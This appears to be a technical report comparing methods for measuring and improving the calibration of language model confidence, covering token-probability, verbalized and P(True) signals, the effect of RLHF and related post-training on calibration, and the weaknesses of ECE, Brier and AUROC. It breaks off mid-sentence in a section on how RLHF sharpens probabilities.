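# Comparing methods for calibrating language model outputs

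## What calibration is and where RLHF enters

A large language model answers a question by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of its answers are wrong. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only six are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, and it is overconfident. A model is underconfident if, for example, it reports 40% confidence on answers it gets right 60% of the time.

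Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. It is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. That also requires right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, a property that Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, calls discrimination and measures separately. To measure either property, an evaluator needs a confidence number for every answer and a judgment of whether it is correct. Correctness is usually easier to establish, at least for questions with short answers.

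### Where the confidence number comes from

A model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, given the text so far. Token-probability methods use these probabilities to measure confidence in an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is small for long answers even when they are good, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter is enough.

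The model assigns this probability to a particular string of words, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president. Even a model that is sure of the fact must divide its probability between the two wordings. Showing the model lettered options avoids this problem.

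Some developers do not disclose token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) worked around this by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how often the most common one appeared. They call the result "label probability". Grimbly computes nearly the same quantity but calls it self-consistency, so a signal's name is a poor guide to how it was computed.

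Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as "80% sure". It works with any model that produces text, and it is the only numerical confidence an ordinary user is likely to see. But the model learned to write this number the same way it learned to write everything else, and nothing forces the number to match the model's underlying probabilities. Models also sometimes fail to produce a parseable confidence, which *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats as a separate fault from producing a bad one.

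There is a third route, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). The evaluator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" from the model's next token. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask "Is this answer correct?" and divide out any probability that went to words other than yes and no:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

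If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the rest to other words, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This confidence applies to the claim rather than its wording, which removes the Washington problem. But it introduces a new problem, because the model has to evaluate an answer that it already gave enough probability to generate. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated, and typically close to 50%, unless the prompt included worked examples.

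These signals can differ widely for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared verbalized and token-probability confidence on the same questions and found that verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. On a set of trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.140 for GPT-3.5's label probability, 0.164 for its P(True) and 0.068 for its verbalized confidence. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but these results show that a model's measured calibration error can more than double depending on which signal is used.

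Part of the disagreement comes from the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets, for 20 settings in all. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness verdict fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. Average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 settings, this change alone reversed whether token-probability or verbalized confidence had the smaller calibration error. Confidence after a bare question is probably low because a chat model tends to reply in a full sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable however well the model knows the fact. Consistent with this, most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt.

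Verbalized confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to rate, and confidence was 0.114 higher on average when the answer was in the dataset's standard form than when it was in another accepted spelling.

Two numbers may also differ because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers the same question 30 times, with some randomness in its output, and is right 20 times. Its chance of solving the question is two in three. But each response is either right or wrong, and a good confidence score for a wrong response would be low. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability calibration, which concerns the model's chance of solving the question, from response calibration, which concerns whether a particular response is right. They show that the two differ in practice as well as in theory.

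### What each training stage optimizes

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, with a loss that is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. If 70% of the passages that begin a certain way continue with one particular word, the best prediction for that word is 70%. Xie and colleagues argue that this is why text prediction favors calibration. Their argument is limited because the model matches what people write, whether or not it is true. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example in *Direct Preference Optimization* of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but surely does not want the model to assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

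Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on example answers. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

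Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the goal. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several answers to the same prompt and fitted a reward model to the rankings, so that the difference between two answers' rewards gives the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. They then trained the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. Leaving out an optional term for ordinary text, training maximizes the average of

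$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution: the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is 1.

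Suppose a model after SFT gives one answer a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, and three out of four labelers prefer the first. The reward difference is then the logarithm of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the odds triple and the first answer's probability rises to 82%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 93%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to above 99.9%. The labelers' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the model's confidence varies only because $\beta$, a training setting, does. No term in the formula ties that confidence to how often such answers are right.

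Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues train directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g(y)$ is how far answer $y$ has gained since training began: the logarithm of its probability now, divided by its probability under the starting model, which is usually the one after SFT. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. As Xie and colleagues note, it depends on that relative gain and not on the probability that either answer ends up with.

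*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for post-training open models, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and a wrong one earns nothing. The reward now depends on correctness but still not on confidence, so a lucky guess earns the same as a near-certain correct answer.

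In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models trained in a now common order, from base model through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. They released the model at every stage, so anyone can measure calibration before and after each one. They also released a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR, so researchers can study RLVR without SFT or DPO.

### What "RLHF" does and does not name

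RLHF was a way to train models to give answers people prefer. InstructGPT was evaluated mainly by how often labelers preferred its outputs to another model's, and its reward had no term for confidence. RLHF becomes a calibration method only if a developer includes confidence in the reward, for example by giving a lower reward for a wrong answer at 95% confidence than for a wrong answer at 55%. Without such a term, RLHF is one of the things that may have disturbed a model's calibration, and its effect has to be measured.

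The literature uses "RLHF" loosely. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reserves the term for the InstructGPT setup, with a reward model fitted to human preferences, and this report does the same. Under this definition, whether training counts as RLHF depends on where the reward comes from, not on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was used to train InstructGPT on human preferences and the *Tulu 3* models on verified answers. GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question, can also work with any reward.

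The experiment by Xie and colleagues contains no human feedback, so it would be a mistake to cite it for what RLHF does to calibration. The paper is clear that its "RL" is GRPO on seven benchmark tasks. Its DPO pairs come from the tasks' own labels, not from people comparing answers. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that had already been through reinforcement learning.

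### What a comparison has to settle

A comparison of calibration methods has to establish how large an error each method leaves, on which confidence signal, and whether the error is equal across groups. A small overall error can hide large errors within groups. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Swahili. With equal numbers of questions in each language, the pooled gap is zero, but the reported confidence is off by 10 points in each language. Grimbly tested 16 African languages and found that, on one benchmark, verbalized confidence was worse calibrated than token-probability confidence in those languages, but not in English.

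Calibrated confidence may still vary with the wording of a question. A model might report 80% confidence on a question and 55% on a paraphrase of it. Its confidence could be well calibrated on average for both the original questions and the paraphrases, and a user would still get a different warning depending on how they phrased the question.

*CALIBER* (2026) compares methods on the same models. Its experiments start with two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, that have been trained to report confidence in a fixed format. Each model is then trained for 500 steps with each reward. Plain RLVR rewards only correct answers, while other methods, including RLCR, also reward accurate confidence. Because the starting point and the amount of training are the same, a difference in calibration is reasonable evidence for or against a reward.

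ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compare different models. They prompted 15 frontier models for verbalized confidence and scored it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Outside tests like this one are needed because developers rarely publish the figures: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found no calibration results in any. A ranking of finished models can help someone choose which to use. But those models differ in size, data and every stage of training at once, so a high place in the ranking is very weak evidence for whatever calibration method the developer used.

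## Measuring calibration error without letting accuracy decide the result

For each of $n$ answers, let $p_i$ be the confidence and $y_i$ the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most papers summarize these pairs with expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score or AUROC. These measures can rank two methods differently. ECE and the Brier score also depend heavily on how many answers are right, so a model can look better calibrated simply because it is more accurate.

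### Three formulas

To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into $B$ groups, called bins. Each bin $b$ has $n_b$ answers, an average confidence $\bar p_b$ and a share of right answers $\bar y_b$. ECE is the average gap between the last two, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no bins:

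$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum in the Brier score if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

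$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

### An example where the measures disagree

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Method X gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Method Y gives 0.95 to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 12 are right.

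All of X's answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Every pair of answers is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

For Y, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 in the high-confidence bin (0.95 against 0.96) and 0.26 in the low-confidence bin (0.5 against 0.24). Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.135. The squared errors are 48 × 0.0025 for the right answers at 0.95, 2 × 0.9025 for the wrong ones, and 50 × 0.25 for all the answers at 0.5. They add up to 14.4 over 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.144. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,824 of them and ties in 552. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,824 + 276) / 2,400 = 0.875.

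| Measure | Method X | Method Y | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.135 | X |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.144 | Y |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | Y |

Y is clearly more useful. Someone with time to check 50 answers could check the ones at 0.5 and catch 38 of the 40 mistakes. With X, they would have to pick 50 at random and would catch about 20.

A reliability diagram shows the calibration errors in individual bins, which ECE averages together. It plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident bin lies below it. X is a single point on the diagonal at 0.6. Y has one point almost on the diagonal at 0.95 and another far below it at 0.5. The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, because the accuracy of a bin with three answers can vary widely by chance.

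ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the average of $p_i - y_i$, which is positive for overconfidence. Y's average confidence is 0.725 and its accuracy is 0.6, so its signed gap is +0.125. This is slightly smaller than Y's ECE because the small underconfidence at 0.95 cancels some of the overconfidence at 0.5. Large errors in opposite directions could cancel completely, so the signed gap supplements ECE but doesn't replace it.

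The Brier score favors Y because it covers both calibration and separation. As Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, note, it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term for how much uncertainty remains. If $g$ runs over groups of answers with the same confidence $p_g$,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(p_g - \bar y_g)^2 + \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar y_g(1-\bar y_g)$$

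The Brier score splits into 0 + 0.24 for X and 0.034 + 0.110 for Y. The first term is easy to remove. Changing Y's confidence values from 0.5 to 0.24 and from 0.95 to 0.96 would reduce its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.110 without changing its AUROC. Changing the values this way can't improve X's score, because X gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define this as a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$. The average Brier penalty is

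$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the reported confidence $q$, so the best choice is $q = p$. For Y's low-confidence group, where 24% of answers are right, reporting 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.25 per answer, while reporting 0.24 gives 0.182. Some reinforcement learning methods use such scoring rules as rewards for this reason.

Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, are not proper. If an answer is right with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.3. A model that minimized this penalty would learn to report a confidence of 1 for any answer to which it assigns a probability above 0.5.

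The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinite. Because models sometimes write "100%", the Brier score is usually more practical for verbalized confidence.

ECE can improve even when the confidences become less informative. If Y's developer replaced both of Y's confidence levels with 0.6, the ECE would fall from 0.135 to 0. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did the same with a real image classifier that was right 85% of the time. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that estimate as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. The ECE was 0.0018, against 0.0259 for temperature scaling,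 a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. But the Brier score, computed here over all possible labels, was 0.275 with the constant confidence, 0.220 with temperature scaling and 0.227 with no correction. The constant confidence therefore had by far the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score.

Accuracy does not reveal the trick, because the answers stay the same. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers, including early ones on language models, reported only accuracy and ECE or its close variants. They recommend always reporting a proper score as well. AUROC would also reveal the trick, which is why *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside ECE.

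A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. A model that reports its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence in every answer scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The 90% model scores better than Y, which scores 0.144, even though its confidence is as uninformative as X's.

### Bins and small samples

X and Y use one or two confidence values, so each value can have its own bin. Token probabilities can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to choose the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. If a model is more than 90% confident in most of its answers, equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave only a handful in each of the others.

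Verbalized confidence tends to bunch on a few values. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Equal-mass bins would then have to split answers with identical confidence, so giving each common value its own bin seems better.

Bins that are too wide hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and 92% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and 78% of them are right. Each group is off by 10 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, binning can only make the error look smaller. When they measured a recalibrated image classifier with 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it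 was at least twice that.

Limited data biases ECE in the other direction, making it too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers at around 80% confidence, divided into ten bins of 20. The expected number of right answers per bin is 16, but some bins will have 14 and others 18. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance deviations add up instead of canceling. The expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true error is zero. With 2,000 answers, the expected ECE would be about 0.02.

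*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) studied this bias by simulating classifiers with known calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes good methods harder to compare because more of their measured error comes from the bias. Equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. The best number of bins grew with sample size, so no fixed number is right for every test.

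One remedy is to subtract the error that chance alone would produce. For the squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues analyze this estimator, which comes from meteorology:

$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\left[(p_g - \bar y_g)^2 - \frac{\bar y_g(1-\bar y_g)}{n_g - 1}\right]$$

For method Y, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0339 to 0.0316. The group at 0.95 contributes slightly less than zero because its gap of 0.01 is smaller than chance would normally produce with 50 answers. The number of answers needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins with the correction, and with the number of bins without it.

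Roelofs and colleagues propose another remedy, the sweep estimator, which starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model should not be less accurate when it is more confident, so a fall is probably noise. The sweep estimator was less biased than the subtraction method for realistic, imperfect classifiers, but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the sweep estimator to language models. The assumption is less secure there, because a model's answers may not be more accurate when it states 90% confidence than when it states 80%.

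The choice of estimator can change which correction looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections on each of ten image classifiers to see which left the smallest error. The standard ECE gave the same result as their best estimate of the true error for 3 of the classifiers, and the sweep version did so for 7.

Both versions of ECE need large test sets. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, samples of fewer than 500 examples could reliably reveal only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. Many language model benchmarks are far smaller than 10,000 examples. Measuring calibration within groups requires even more data, because each group contains only some of the answers.

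*The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly draws subsets from a test of 771 items and computes the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. Using fewer items inflates the ECE only modestly here because the model is badly miscalibrated, and chance matters most when the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are small. The figure of 0.008 understates how much the ECE would vary on new data, because any two subsets of 500 share at least 229 items.

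Bin edges cause a smaller problem. A confidence that moves from 0.799 to 0.801 can cross into another bin and change the ECE abruptly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of ECE, which has no bin edges, alongside the version with ten equal-width bins.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC needs no bins, but it depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged even if this makes them badly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment than calibration for this reason, but that depends on the application. The order is enough for a company that sends the least certain tenth of its model's answers to a human, while a patient who reads "90% sure" needs the number itself to be accurate.

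A more accurate model does not always have a higher AUROC. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. On one set, the most accurate model (63% correct) had the lowest AUROC, 0.760, and the least accurate (48% correct) had the highest, 0.847. Still, accuracy and AUROC are not wholly separate. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that a model's ability at a task determines how much information its confidence can be based on.

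Cacioli also objects that AUROC does not account for the share of answers that are correct, and proposes instead dividing the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. In this experiment, switching to this measure did not change the order of the four models on the main question set.

The automatic grader in earlier versions of the paper rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, as judged by humans. It tended to reject correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models write longer sentences than others. Fixing this raised the models' measured accuracy by between 2.7 and 13.3 percentage points, and the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative fell to third of four. ECE and the Brier score rely on the same verdicts, so anyone comparing calibration methods should check the grader against human judgments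 before deciding how to bin the confidence scores.

### How accuracy changes the score

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can yield a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

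The same effect distorts comparisons between models. Suppose model A always reports 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, and model B always reports 0.85 and is right 60% of the time. A's ECE is 0.15 and B's is 0.25, so A looks better calibrated. A's ECE is lower because A is wrong less often, even though A is more confident than B when it is wrong.

To see how A would score at B's accuracy, give each of its right answers a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones now count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. A's weighted accuracy is 60%, its confidence is still 0.95, and its ECE becomes 0.35, so B now looks better calibrated. The Brier ranking also reverses, because A's score rises from 0.183 to 0.363, while B's is 0.303. AUROC stays at 0.5 for both. This kind of weighting never changes AUROC, because it doesn't change the distribution of confidence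 among right answers or among wrong answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the general relationship. Let $a$ be accuracy, $\mu_1$ the average confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ the average confidence on wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

Two models that both average 0.9 confidence on right answers and 0.7 on wrong ones can have different ECEs because their accuracy differs. The ECE is 0.22 at 60% accuracy and 0.06 at 80%. The Brier score also changes with accuracy, and the change is linear if the confidence given to right and wrong answers stays the same.

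### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

Yang and colleagues propose a framework called ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation. It compares two models in three ways, which they call views:

- **Instance-aligned:** keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and compute ECE or the Brier score on those. The two models then have the same accuracy on the same questions.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep all the questions, but weight the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other's, as in the example of A and B.
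- **Candidate-aligned:** collect both models' answers to each question, and have each model give its confidence in both. The models now judge the same set of answers.

They applied these views to open models, comparing a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They also tested the effect of thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, by comparing Qwen3 models with the mode on and off, and GPT-OSS models at high and low reasoning effort. The tests were two sets of factual questions, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three that emphasize reasoning: GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. Each comparison used verbalized confidence, P(True) and self-consistency, here the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the first.

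Across 40 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ordinary ECE was −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because more accurate models might also be better at judging their own answers. The 40 points also come from only eight pairs of models, so they are not independent.

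The reversals are more direct evidence. Here is the ECE for verbalized confidence on TriviaQA, where the smaller Qwen2.5 model was right 41% of the time and the larger one 72%:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

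The larger model is clearly better calibrated than the smaller one by ordinary ECE, but much worse after weighting. The two are about equal on the questions where both had the same outcome, and the larger model is better again when both score the same answers.

Yang and colleagues count a reversal whenever the model with the better ordinary score has the worse score in one of the views. For model size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence signal, the measure and the view. With three model pairs and five datasets, 53% is 8 of 15 comparisons. For thinking mode, the highest rate was 65%, which occurred with self-consistency under the candidate-aligned view.

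These are the extremes. Over all 720 comparisons, 265 (37%) were reversals, counting even gaps as small as the 0.006 in the instance-aligned row. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 held up in at least 95% of the resamples. They also applied a stricter test, which required both the ordinary and adjusted gaps to be clearly different from zero, with opposite signs. For ECE, 31 of 120 combinations of confidence signal, model pair and dataset passed this test in at least one view. That share, about a quarter, is probably a fairer summary than 53% or 65%, and it is still too large to ignore. Reversals were noticeably more common when the models' accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points.

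Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default because it uses every question. The instance-aligned view serves as a check. In 79% of cases, the two views agreed on whether the ranking reversed. They treat the candidate-aligned view as a diagnostic, since it measures how well a model judges a given set of answers, including another model's.

### What the adjustment can and cannot settle

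The tests cover only open models, so the reversal rates may not hold for the leading commercial ones. Two of the datasets have about 200 questions each, which is a small sample for estimating ECE. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the adjusted rankings predict anything useful, such as which model is better at deciding when not to answer.

A deeper problem with weighting answers by whether they turned out to be right is that a model can score worse because it is more accurate. Suppose model C reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, and model D reports 0.65 and is right 60% of the time. C is perfectly calibrated and D is slightly overconfident. But after C's answers are weighted to match D's 60% accuracy, C has an ECE of 0.20 and D has an ECE of 0.05.

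Lerch and colleagues show that this happens because a proper scoring rule stops being proper when its weights depend on the outcome. With the weights from the example, 0.75 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time would get its best Brier score by reporting 0.6. In their own simulation, an ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for a forecast that was always 2.5 too high. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The same objection applies to the instance-aligned view, which also selects questions by outcome. The candidate-aligned view avoids this problem by keeping every candidate answer, but it no longer measures only a model's confidence in its own answers.

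The distribution-aligned view also assumes that if a model were less accurate, its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers would each stay the same. That seems doubtful, because if harder questions lowered A's accuracy to 60%, a good confidence signal would fall too.

Users also experience the raw error, not the adjusted one. Someone who relies on model A sees answers at 95% confidence that are right 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points rather than the adjusted 35. With model B, the raw gap is 25 points. Ordinary ECE on questions like the user's own is therefore the relevant calibration measure for choosing between finished models, alongside accuracy and a proper score.

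The adjusted figure is more useful for finding out why a score improved. Suppose a training method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% while its confidence stays at 0.9 on every answer. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10, which benefits users, but the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reweighting the trained model's answers to 60% accuracy returns ECE to 0.30, which shows that the whole gain came from accuracy. A correction that changes only the confidence numbers doesn't affect accuracy, so no adjustment is needed.

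## What RLHF and other post-training do to calibration

To judge a correction to a chat model's confidence, it helps to know how well calibrated the uncorrected model and its base model were. Base models, which have had no post-training, are often well calibrated when they answer directly. The chat models built from them are usually overconfident, and researchers disagree about how much of the overconfidence RLHF causes.

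### Why maximizing likelihood favors calibration

Pretraining and SFT both maximize likelihood, the probability that the model gives to its training text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why this should calibrate whole answers as well as single tokens. Suppose that on a group of questions a model gives its top answer 70% and one rival 30%, but the top answer is right only 60% of the time and the rival the other 40%. The average loss (the logarithmic score) is 0.696, and lowering the model's confidence in its top answer to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training moves toward lower loss, so it should correct errors this easy to fix.

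Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them. The proof does not show whether training finds these adjustments. They conjecture that it does if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, however it words its reply, but much less plausibly for a problem that takes a page of algebra. To test the conjecture, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were more predictable were better calibrated.

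The argument doesn't apply to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because they do not minimize this loss. Models trained with them could still be calibrated, but there is no general reason to expect it.

### How RLHF sharpens probabilities

With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model that RLHF starts from, the ideal result given earlier is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

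where $\propto$ leaves out the final rescaling. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 60% and 40%, the first has a reward 1 higher than the second, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of 1.5 are multiplied by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and become 11.1. The trained model gives the answers 92% and 8%. If the reference model was calibrated and the reward says nothing about correctness, the first answer is still right 60% of the time, and the model is now overconfident by 32 points.

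Bayes' rule also multiplies odds when new evidence comes in. The trained model would be calibrated if a reward lead of 1 made the first answer's odds of being right 7.4 times higher. A good reward model may contain information that the reference model lacks, which would justify some of the increase. But labelers also judge tone and helpfulness, and nothing in RLHF sets $\beta$ to match the strength of the evidence.

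In one special case, the damage is simple. Suppose the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the reference probability, $r = c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $c$ positive. Then

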